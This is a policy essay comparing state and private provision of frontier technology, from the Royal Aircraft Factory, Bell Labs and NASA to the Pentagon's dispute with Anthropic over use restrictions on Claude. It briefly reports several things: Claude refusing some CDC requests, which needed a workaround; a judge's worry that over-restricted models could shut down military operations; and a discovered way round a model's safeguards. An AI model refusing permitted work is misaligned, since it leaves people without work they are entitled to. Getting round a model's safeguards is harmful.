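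A better explanation is that the same man was responsible for both the aircraft's designer and the customer who chose them. Sir David Henderson commanded the Army's flying corps and was also responsible for the Factory. In 1917 Burgoyne read out an official proposal to build 30 aeroplanes of a new Factory type before the first one had flown. A private firm might have been just as optimistic, but it would have had to convince a separate buyer.

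Ministers decided in 1916 to keep the Factory out of large-scale manufacture. Even Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, who told the House of Lords that government never does anything as well as a private individual, wanted it to continue research and experiment. In 1918 it became the Royal Aircraft Establishment and concentrated on research and testing. By then it had lost many of its best people. Geoffrey de Havilland, who had worked on its early aeroplanes, left for a private company in 1914, and Burgoyne named several senior engineers who had since taken good jobs in industry. Private makers thus gained skills developed at public expense.

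The US Navy opened its own aircraft factory in Philadelphia during the First World War. It wanted an assured supply, a place to build experimental machines, and cost figures for dealing with private manufacturers, according to *Problems of the Naval Aircraft Factory During the War* (1919). When military orders collapsed after the war, private manufacturers blamed "government competition" for part of their troubles. *The Naval Aircraft Factory, the American Aviation Industry, and Government Competition, 1919–1928* (Trimble, 1986) describes how officials responded by making the factory part of a buying policy that also helped the private firms.

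The Naval Aircraft Factory resumed production in the 1930s, after the Vinson-Trammell Act required the Navy to make at least a tenth of its aircraft and engines in government plants. The factory built 997 N3N training biplanes, according to *Naval Aircraft Factory N3N*, and powered them with an engine whose rights and tooling the Navy had bought from Wright, a private firm. Trimble mentions anecdotal evidence that this engine work led private makers to cut their prices substantially. The factory was therefore useful as a check on private prices and as a reliable producer of a settled design, but building a biplane trainer does not show that it could have led the industry in new designs.

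### Why Bell could afford to wait

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, is the best evidence that a regulated monopoly can invent. Its staff made the first transistor in 1947 and the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and Claude Shannon published the mathematical theory of information while working there.

AT&T could fund research that might take decades. Its local telephone companies paid it a percentage of their revenue for research and other services, and regulators generally let them recover the money from customers. If the network had 40 million telephones, a project costing $4 million a year would add 10 cents a year to the bill for each one. AT&T also owned the lines, the exchanges and the factories that equipped them, so it could use any improvement throughout the network for as long as the equipment lasted. It had a practical reason to look for something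 like the transistor, because the vacuum tubes in its amplifiers burned out and the mechanical switches in its exchanges wore out.

Regulation alone did not produce Bell Labs. American electricity companies worked under similar rules and never built anything comparable. AT&T also did not use everything it invented. In the 1930s the Bell engineer Clarence Hickman built a working answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape, but the company stopped the research because managers feared that customers would trust the telephone less if their calls could be recorded. In a competitive market another firm might have sold the machine, but AT&T could keep it off its own network.

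The 1956 settlement that let AT&T keep its manufacturing arm also required it to license all its existing patents without royalties. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) used this to measure how much Bell's control of its inventions had held back other inventors. They compared how often later patents cited each Bell patent with how often they cited other companies' patents that matched it exactly on characteristics such as age and technical field.

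The matching is necessary because patents attract fewer citations as they age. Suppose that Bell patents drew 200 citations in the years before the settlement and 117 in the years after it, while citations to the matched patents fell from 200 to 100. Inventors would then have built on Bell's work 17 per cent more than they otherwise would have. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) estimated an increase of this size in a working-paper version of the study, and it came mainly from young and small companies. Citations are an imperfect measure, since many are trivial and some inventions are never patented.

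The published study found a lasting increase, but only outside telecommunications. AT&T's local companies kept buying from AT&T's own factories, so a newcomer with free use of the patents still had hardly anyone to sell to. Newcomers in other industries did not have to compete with AT&T, because the settlement confined it to regulated communications. Although the regulated monopoly was good at making discoveries, it was poor at letting others use them. A government that turned a frontier lab into a utility could expect the same problem, and patent licences would help less, because AI companies keep much of what they know secret instead of patenting it.

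### Two ways to pay for a rocket

When NASA buys rockets from private companies, it traditionally directs the design, reimburses the contractor's costs and owns the hardware. Starting in 2006, for cargo flights to the International Space Station, it instead paid companies fixed sums as they reached agreed milestones. The companies owned their rockets and had to find the rest of the money.

SpaceX developed its Falcon 9 rocket under the second method. It reported spending about $300 million on the Falcon 9, plus $90 million on a smaller predecessor, the Falcon 1. NASA verified both figures, according to Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*. NASA also used its standard cost model to estimate what the Falcon 9 should have cost, and reported two rounds of results in *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011).

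| Estimate, in millions of 2010 dollars | NASA's traditional approach | More commercial approach |
|---|---|---|
| First round, with one flight rocket | 3,977 | 1,695 |
| Revised round, with two test rockets | 1,383 | 443 |

Zapata, a NASA cost analyst, uses NASA's first estimate for the traditional method to argue that the new method was about ten times cheaper. NASA cut that estimate by almost two-thirds after its staff visited SpaceX and learned, among other things, how much hardware the company had carried over from the Falcon 1 or bought off the shelf. The revised estimate is about three and a half times SpaceX's reported $390 million.

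About half of the difference between the two revised estimates comes from the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for overruns, all of which NASA left out of the commercial version. A private company also has to meet unexpected costs, although it pays for them itself. The model also assumes that a traditional contract brings unstable requirements and less efficient teams. The Falcon 9 was certainly much cheaper than NASA's experience would have predicted, but the model cannot measure how much of the saving came from the form of contract. SpaceX attributed its low costs to its small workforce and to making parts itself. It estimated that each dollar it paid a subcontractor cost it $3 to $5, because of overheads and profits further down the chain.

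NASA helped SpaceX develop the Falcon 9 and the Dragon cargo capsule. By Zapata's figures, it paid the company $396 million for this work between 2006 and 2011, while SpaceX put in $454 million. NASA specialists advised SpaceX's engineers, and Dragon's heat shield derives from a material that NASA developed. At the end of 2008, when SpaceX was close to bankruptcy, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract for cargo deliveries. NASA also backed another company, Rocketplane Kistler, which failed. Because the agency paid by milestone, it lost only about $39 million and could fund another firm instead.

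The most important invention, the reusable booster, came later, and NASA had not contracted for it. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in 2015 and first reflew one in 2017. A government-funded test rocket, the DC-X, had landed upright in the 1990s, but no agency turned it into a working launcher. SpaceX owned its rockets and kept whatever it saved, so it had much more reason to make them reusable than a contractor whose costs are reimbursed.

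Congress ordered NASA's Space Launch System (SLS) in 2010, and NASA used its traditional method to buy it, awarding the main contracts to private companies, including Boeing and Northrop Grumman, without competition and reimbursing their costs. In *NASA's Transition of the Space Launch System to a Commercial Services Contract* (2023), NASA's Office of Inspector General projected spending of $23.8 billion on the rocket by 2025. The first launch came nearly four years late. Managing costs typically counted for only a quarter of a contractor's performance score, so overruns had little effect on its fees. The inspector general also found that contractors had built privately owned technical data into the design, which kept rivals from bidding. Scott, an official in the inspector general's office, told Congress that each launch would cost at least $4.2 billion, including the crew capsule and ground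 equipment.

The rocket works. It flew without a crew in 2022, and on 1 April 2026 it launched four astronauts on the first human journey to the Moon since 1972 (Cutmore, 2026, *Artemis II in pictures*). It costs more than the Falcon 9 partly because it lifts far heavier loads.

In February 2026 NASA abandoned a more powerful version of the SLS so it could fly a standard one more often, and it dropped plans for a space station in lunar orbit. NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) records what happened to the contracts. The last column extrapolates past trends, so it is only a rough guide.

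| Cancelled or repurposed system | Main contractor | Early contract value | Value when NASA stopped work | Original delivery date | Projected delivery date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper stage | Boeing | $962 million | Almost $2 billion | March 2021 | November 2028 |
| Adapter between rocket and capsule | Dynetics | $131 million | $353 million | August 2021 | May 2030 |
| Second launch tower | Bechtel | $383 million | Almost $1.6 billion | March 2023 | December 2026 |
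| Living module for the lunar station | Northrop Grumman | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion | May 2025 | July 2031 |

Private companies built all four, so these failures are evidence against a customer ordering before it knows what it wants and then paying for the consequences, not against state-owned manufacturing. NASA hired Bechtel to build the tower while the upper stage the tower was meant to serve was still early in its design. The agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, promised in October 2026 to stop creating programmes "too big to fail, too costly to succeed" and to resist "the lobby of suppliers" (Isaacman (2026), in *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*).

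Fixed-price contracts do not by themselves prevent cost overruns and delays. NASA put the living module on a fixed-price contract in 2021 but went back to reimbursing costs in 2024 because it had trouble running a development project on fixed terms. Private companies that deliver cargo to the Moon for NASA at fixed prices have also struggled. Their costs rose by a total of $208.2 million, and the average time from contract to launch was 44 months instead of 30, according to Ex Terra's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA's Moon Lander Programs*. SpaceX had an easier start with the Falcon 9 because it used familiar rocket technology, knew where the space station was and what it needed, and could sell launches to other customers.

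### What states have produced in AI

A frontier lab has to develop new models while running existing ones for millions of people. It tries out ideas, trains a model using the best of them and starts again within months. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Most of the research computing went on experiments and other work, not on the final training of the models it released. A public lab that budgeted only for a final training run would therefore leave out most of the cost.

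Spending has since grown greatly. In February 2026 Amazon told investors that it expected to invest about $200 billion that year, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, expected to invest $175–185 billion. Most of this was for data centres and chips, which also serve cloud customers and other products. Even so, Amazon's figure alone roughly equals the US government's annual spending on all research and development.

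Few governments have tried to compete on that scale. Switzerland's Apertus model was well behind the frontier when it was released. Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute came closer with Falcon 180B, which it trained on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. Falcon led the rankings of open models in September 2023, but within a year Meta and several Chinese companies had released stronger ones. A state can pay for one model close to the frontier, but to stay there it has to pay for every new generation.

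China's early state-backed effort followed Farnborough's pattern. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which receives government money, announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). That was ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, though a larger model is not necessarily better. Researchers from the project helped found Zhipu and Moonshot, commercial labs that have since become more prominent than the academy.

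The Chinese state now mostly steers AI companies without owning them, although local government funds hold shares in some, including Zhipu. According to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, companies must register their models with the authorities, and officials can influence them through data rules, security reviews, government orders and access to computing. State-owned companies also build computing centres that private developers can use. The article argues that Beijing has little need to seize a lab because it can already make one serve national aims, and that a seizure could drive away the lab's best researchers and slow its work.

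That argument is plausible but untested, because China has not nationalised a leading lab. Its private developers' models trail the American leaders by only months, which shows at least that heavy state influence is compatible with rapid invention. The Cairo Review warns that the controls could gradually become heavy enough to stifle experiment.

The US government has chosen to supply computers and data. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to link its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI-assisted research. The mission aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the mission depends partly on private labs and was not designed to replace them.

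Public data may be the government's strongest contribution. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from a public archive that scientists had been filling since 1971. A private company would have struggled to justify funding that archive for five decades, just as few private companies could have afforded Bell's research into new materials.

### What a public lab would need

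A government that wanted its own lab to stay at the frontier would first have to raise the lab's budget as fast as rivals raise their spending. Suppose a public lab and a private one each spend $10 billion this year. If the private lab doubles its spending annually and the legislature raises the public budget by 5 per cent a year, in two years the public lab will spend about $11 billion and the private lab $40 billion. Better ideas can close some of that gap, but a lab with less computing power can test fewer ideas. Legislatures usually set budgets one year at a time, which makes it hard to place long-term orders for chips and electricity.

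The lab would also have to keep its researchers. Farnborough lost its engineers to companies that offered good posts, and the pay gap is now far wider. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers more than $100 million over several years, while the normal American civil service scale stops at about $200,000 a year. A contractor-run laboratory can pay more than the civil service, but not amounts like Meta's. The civil service rates that Schneier and Sanders propose would save money, but the lab might lose the researchers it depends on.

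The lab's managers would need to be free to back an idea like Busk's without asking a minister, and to abandon a design that had stopped working. Congress prescribed much of the SLS in law, and such direction would be dangerous in a field where the best method can change within a year. The lab would also need customers who could refuse its product. If the ministry that ran the lab also chose the armed forces' models, it might keep an outdated one in service, as the Army did with the B.E.2c.

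Running a finished model is more predictable than developing one, so the state could give that task to a contractor or an ordinary cloud company, just as private firms built aeroplanes to Farnborough's drawings. For a fraction of the price of a frontier lab, the state could instead set up a public establishment that does research and tests what private companies make, as Farnborough did after 1918. Its staff would need access to unreleased models and enough skill to judge them. The government would know much more about what it was buying, but it would still depend on private companies to build it.

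## Who decides how the product may be used?

When governments leave development to private companies, the companies may want a say in how officials use the product. A supplier can forbid certain uses of its product through a contract term called a use restriction. The arms trade has long had such restrictions, but a company that sells a bomber does not normally have a say in its targets. Governments usually impose the restrictions on one another. In 2022, for example, Switzerland refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition to Ukraine.

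Software and communications companies have more influence because many of them keep running the service after the sale. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its employees protested. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's computers. Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the Pentagon but rule out two uses.

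### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX switched on Starlink, its satellite internet service, in Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian units soon used it to direct artillery and fly drones. Many of the terminals were gifts, and no contract specified in detail where the service had to work or what the army could do with it.

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones, guided through Starlink, against the Russian fleet in Crimea, but the drones lost their connection near the coast. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink, that Musk had ordered engineers to turn the coverage off. Isaacson soon corrected this, saying that coverage near Crimea had never been on but the Ukrainians had thought it was. They asked Musk to enable it, and he refused because he thought SpaceX would become complicit in a major act of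 war.

Musk had therefore declined to extend a service, not cut one off. That distinction matters legally because nobody had promised Ukraine coverage there, but it made no difference to the failed attack. In July 2025 Reuters reported a more serious episode, in which Musk ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian offensive in late September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, but it does not dispute that it restricted some military uses. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had acted to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones.

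By June 2023 the Pentagon was paying SpaceX for service in Ukraine, and it later bought Starshield, a version of the service for military users. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, said the armed forces could rely on commercial systems in wartime only if they had assurances that they would be available. A paying customer can write such assurances into a contract, whereas Ukraine had depended largely on goodwill. But this worked only because SpaceX was willing to sell a military service.

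### Two restrictions on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Neither side disputes most of the history set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for the public, and allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They always forbade two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these restrictions as a danger at the time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

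In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform, and asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

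The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

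### The right to decide

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026), a post on the law blog Dorf on Law, points out that this makes the dispute puzzling. Mass surveillance is already unlawful, and autonomous weapons probably break international law under current conditions, so an "any lawful purpose" term would arguably exclude both and leave the two sides little to fight about.

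Hart's idea of residual control explains the puzzle better than either side's immediate plans. The parties disagreed about who would judge a case that nobody had foreseen. Suppose the Pentagon sees a 2 per cent chance of an emergency in which a forbidden use would be worth $10 billion. The right to decide is then worth $200 million to the Pentagon, as much as the whole contract, even if it has no plan to exercise that right. Anthropic might equally see a 2 per cent chance of a mistake or an abuse that does $10 billion of harm. A higher price could settle an ordinary hold-up, but Anthropic was not asking for more money.

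The strongest argument for the Pentagon is that the government, unlike a company's executives, answers to voters for how it fights. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Even a narrow restriction leaves unclear cases. A system that shoots down incoming missiles may have to fire before anyone can approve it, and an officer can't stop to ask whether the supplier would call that autonomous warfare. Michael said Anthropic had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to phone for an exception in real time.

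Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports identified it as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Still, a commander might reasonably worry about a supplier that asks such questions in the middle of a campaign. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

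Anthropic's best argument is about what its product can do. Amodei wrote that the proposals came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The maker of a jet engine likewise tells the air force at what temperature it will break. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for AI. For example, an agency can buy Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of such records into detailed profiles of individuals. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, and the Center for Democracy & Technology also argued, in a brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that existing law does not adequately limit such surveillance.

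Anthropic added that it had never tried to limit Claude's use in individual operations, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting the company, as did employees of OpenAI and Google.

The case for each restriction has a different weakness. Anthropic's technical objection to letting a model control a weapon would no longer hold if testing one day showed that a model was reliable enough. Testing can't settle how much surveillance a democracy should allow. If the law has a gap, Congress is the obvious body to fill it, but until it does, either the supplier or the Pentagon will decide.

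### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president send a compulsory order to any company capable of filling it, and a company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime. In 2020 President Trump used these powers to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it was already preparing to do. In 2023 President Biden used another part of the Act to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. The Act originally allowed the government to requisition property too, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

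An order to Anthropic could have demanded any of three things:

- The existing model, ahead of other customers. The Act plainly allows this, but Anthropic was already supplying the model.
- The existing model without the two restrictions. This needed no engineering, because on the Pentagon's version of Claude the restrictions were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.
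- A new model, trained to do things that Claude would otherwise refuse or do badly.

Anthropic could have challenged an order to drop the restrictions. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a compulsory order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, since the public accepted a stricter policy. The government could have answered that a company must not use its standard terms to defeat an order for national defence, or it could have changed the rules. No court has decided the question, because Hegseth did not carry out this threat.

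An order for a new model would have been even harder to defend, because the rules also let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Some of Claude's limits come from its training, and a contract cannot remove them. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic and its partners had to find a workaround.

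Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, argues that the Pentagon's demand required new Claude models willing to take part in surveillance and autonomous warfare. On this view, the Constitution protects Anthropic as it protected the website designer in *303 Creative*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not compel her to create wedding sites for same-sex couples. The argument depends on judges treating the training of a model as expression. It also assumes that the existing model would have refused these tasks, because if dropping a contract term was enough, the Pentagon was not asking Anthropic to create anything.

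Compulsion also has a practical limit, because the government would need the company's organisation, as it did in the Bethlehem shipyard case. Officials can check that a model arrives on time, but they would struggle to tell whether reluctant researchers had done their best work on it. If the Pentagon suspected Anthropic of sabotage, it would have had even less reason to trust a model the company had trained under orders.

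### Two laws, two judgments

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review decisions under one of the two laws. The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
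| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

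In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, violating the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She relied partly on Michael's memorandum, which said that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also thought the government's conduct did not fit its stated fears, since it had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security, kept negotiating after the designation, and later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work.

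The technical evidence also favoured Anthropic. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude during an operation. But once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. The government stopped pressing the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. A supplier that delivers a copy of its software therefore has much less power than SpaceX, which can change Starlink's coverage at any time.

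Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The record did not discuss less drastic measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, the negotiator, although the regulations assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis to bar contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She left the Pentagon free to choose a supplier other than Anthropic.

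The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act, citing the military conflict then under way. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow. On this reading a supplier can be designated without a bad motive, because the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

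The majority accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch. It reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). This is the best answer to Lin's point about testing. The Pentagon can reject a new version, but it would then be left with an older model that would be outdated within months. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-restricted models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

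The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a term the department considered essential. It treated the lack of advance notice as harmless because Anthropic had been able to respond afterwards and Hegseth had refused in June to reconsider. The majority did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower definition in section 3252, so the two courts agree more about the statutes than their results suggest. They disagree mainly about the Pentagon's motive.

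Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not fit the definition in the 2018 Act. She concluded from the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", that Congress meant deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. She did not think the Act covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

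The phrase "any person" supports the majority, since it is broader than "an adversary". But the majority defines "manipulate" so broadly that it could cover every AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, and that Congress's own words show it had other threats in mind.

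The size of the penalty also affects future bargaining. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least ten times the value of the whole contract. That estimate includes the ban on dealings with contractors, which Lin blocked, so the surviving designation should cost less. But a supplier that risks losing much more than the contract is worth will concede terms it would not accept for the contract price alone, and the Pentagon could use that threat to demand them.

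On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive. Until the court acts, the Pentagon and its contractors cannot use Claude for Pentagon work, but other federal agencies can still use it.

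The Pentagon turned to Anthropic's competitors. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, agreed to supply its Grok model without restrictions, according to Lawfare, a site on national security law. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work the day after Hegseth moved against Anthropic, and said it had kept limits similar to Anthropic's. But its published contract rules out autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and Hegseth can rewrite Pentagon policy. The contract's ban on surveillance covers only "unconstrained monitoring" of private information. OpenAI's terms therefore leave most doubtful cases to the Pentagon, which Anthropic had refused to do.

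### Who decides when a model is ready

The government and Anthropic soon disagreed about Claude Fable 5 as well, but this time the government wanted tighter limits than the supplier did. In June 2026 officials learned of a way round the model's safeguards and found Anthropic's response unsatisfactory. According to a commentary on the blog New Savanna (2026), the export controls that followed barred anyone abroad and any foreign national inside the United States from using the model, and lasted only weeks.

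American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if the foreigner is in the United States. A lab with millions of users cannot check everyone's nationality, so a rule restricting foreigners' access forced Anthropic to suspend the model for Americans too. The rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said a rival model, GPT-5.5, could find the same software weaknesses.

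The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* calls the action rushed, opaque and legally dubious, because officials used a narrow power over exports to stop Americans from using an American product at home. It also notes that Anthropic had often asked governments for real authority to block unsafe models. The company could therefore hardly object to such a power existing. A stronger complaint is that no law set out what evidence officials needed, how quickly they had to decide, or how a lab could appeal.

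In June Trump also signed an executive order under which labs can voluntarily give the government access to new models before release. Early access lets officials find a dangerous weakness before the public does, and delaying a model then harms the lab much less than withdrawing it later. But a lab that has seen the government shut down a competitor's model has a strong reason to volunteer. OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 for officials, although no statute required it to.

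### Would another arrangement have settled it?

If the state had fully owned Anthropic, it could have told managers to drop both restrictions, and nobody could have sued over the order. A 5 per cent stake like the one OpenAI reportedly offered would have changed nothing, but a golden share could have worked if its veto covered the terms of use. Ownership would not have made Claude reliable enough to control a weapon. Engineers in a public lab could give the same warning, but a minister could overrule them, and they could only comply or resign. The public would then depend on other checks to prevent abuse by the state.

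Regulation could have settled the dispute if Congress had combined a duty to serve with a list of uses that a lab may refuse. Congress could put autonomous weapons and mass surveillance on that list, or forbid the military to use AI for them at all. Either law would bind Hegseth and his successors, which a department policy would not. A regulator with power only over prices, such as Britain's Single Source Regulations Office, could not have settled the dispute.

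Hegseth could point to other vendors, so the Pentagon could already end the contract and buy elsewhere, as Huddleston and DeHaven recommend. The government argued that its ordinary purchasing powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Lin noted that the usual rules for barring unsuitable companies also cover subcontractors. Competition settles a dispute over use only while some capable supplier accepts the customer's terms. If every leading lab had insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have faced the same choice with each.

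A better contract might have avoided the break. It could have defined an autonomous weapon and let the Pentagon use Claude in one after the model passed an agreed test. It could have guaranteed that the Pentagon could keep running any version it had already received, which is possible because a model, unlike a satellite service, can be copied. An arbiter with a security clearance could have ruled on doubtful cases within hours. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that the two sides had nearly agreed on wording. But an arbiter would have taken some decisions away from the Pentagon, and Hegseth had said that no supplier would ever hold a veto over it.

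## Is frontier AI a monopoly, and can a supplier be replaced?

The Pentagon could drop Claude because other labs accepted the Pentagon's terms. The case for public ownership or utility rules is much stronger if a government cannot easily switch suppliers, either because frontier AI is a natural monopoly or because switching costs so much that having several suppliers hardly helps.

### The test for a natural monopoly

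A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. If *C* is the cost of production, and two firms would produce *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, the condition is:

*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

AI seems to fit the definition of a natural monopoly, because a lab pays a large sum once to train a model and then a small amount each time someone uses it. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses round figures of $1 billion to train a recent OpenAI model and $5 billion to run it for ChatGPT's users. One lab serving everyone would spend $6 billion, while two labs that each trained a model and served half the users would spend $7 billion between them.

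Almost any product with a one-off cost passes this test, including novels and video games. A more useful measure is how much a second producer wastes. Goldstein and Salib consider $1 billion small beside the $13 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2025, and conclude that AI is not a natural monopoly. Strictly, their figures show only that a second lab costs little, not that AI fails the test. They also leave out most of the cost of research, which accounted for an estimated $5 billion of OpenAI's $7 billion computing bill in 2024.

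| Number of labs sharing the market | Fixed cost 1, running cost 5 ($ billion) | Fixed cost 5, running cost 2 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 7 |
| Two | 7 | 12 |
| Four | 9 | 22 |

If all research is counted, a second lab raises the total by 71 per cent instead of 17. The higher figure overstates the waste, since rival labs try different ideas and learn from each other's results.

The test also assumes that every firm makes the same product. If programmers prefer one model and lawyers another, a single lab would have to train both and would save nothing. Even if one general model could serve everyone, the cheapest arrangement might not be the best. If users get 10 of value from a single model and 12 from a choice of two, their gain net of the costs in the first column is 4 with one lab and 5 with two.

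A leading model also loses its advantage quickly. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of given ability halves every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. If railway track had become cheaper that fast, a second company could soon have built a parallel line and undercut the first. In late 2024 DeepSeek trained a model far better than OpenAI's GPT-4 for just over $5 million, excluding its earlier research, while GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Any lab still charging GPT-4 prices would have lost its customers.

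### How many labs are near the frontier

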